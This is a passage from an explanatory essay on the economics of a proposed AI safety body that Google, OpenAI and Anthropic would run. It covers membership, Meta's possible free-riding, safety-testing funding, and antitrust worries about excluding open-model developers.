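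The law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they can't avoid its fees by staying out. The new body would lack that advantage. The three AI companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled in Washington. Nobody has yet explained how the new body would enforce its rules.

Meta may well stay out. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He may simply believe this, but the five-party example suggests that Meta could also gain by staying out. If the other three prevent a scandal that would have hurt the whole industry, Meta benefits without paying.

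李's Chinese-language account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The membership rules are still undecided. The working group is still discussing whether the body should run its own safety tests, partly because some members doubt that the government's testing centre has enough resources.

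If it runs tests, some of the members' money could pay for safety work on one another's models, perhaps including unreleased ones. If it only writes standards and certifies auditors, each company will keep paying for its own safety work. The reported plans don't include funding for alignment research.

A body with three members would also tend to choose projects by what they are worth to those three. Together they capture more of the spillover than any one of them, so they should undervalue useful research less than a single funder does. But they could still agree on something that hurts everyone else, like the fraud system in project E. For example, a testing standard that costs $20 million to meet might be a minor expense for Google but ruin a start-up. Some people in the industry already worry that the new body could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

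America's competition authorities share this concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let frontier developers coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Giving smaller developers and the public board seats, with a say over which projects get money, might reduce that suspicion. It would also help the body notice when a project harms people who aren't paying for it.
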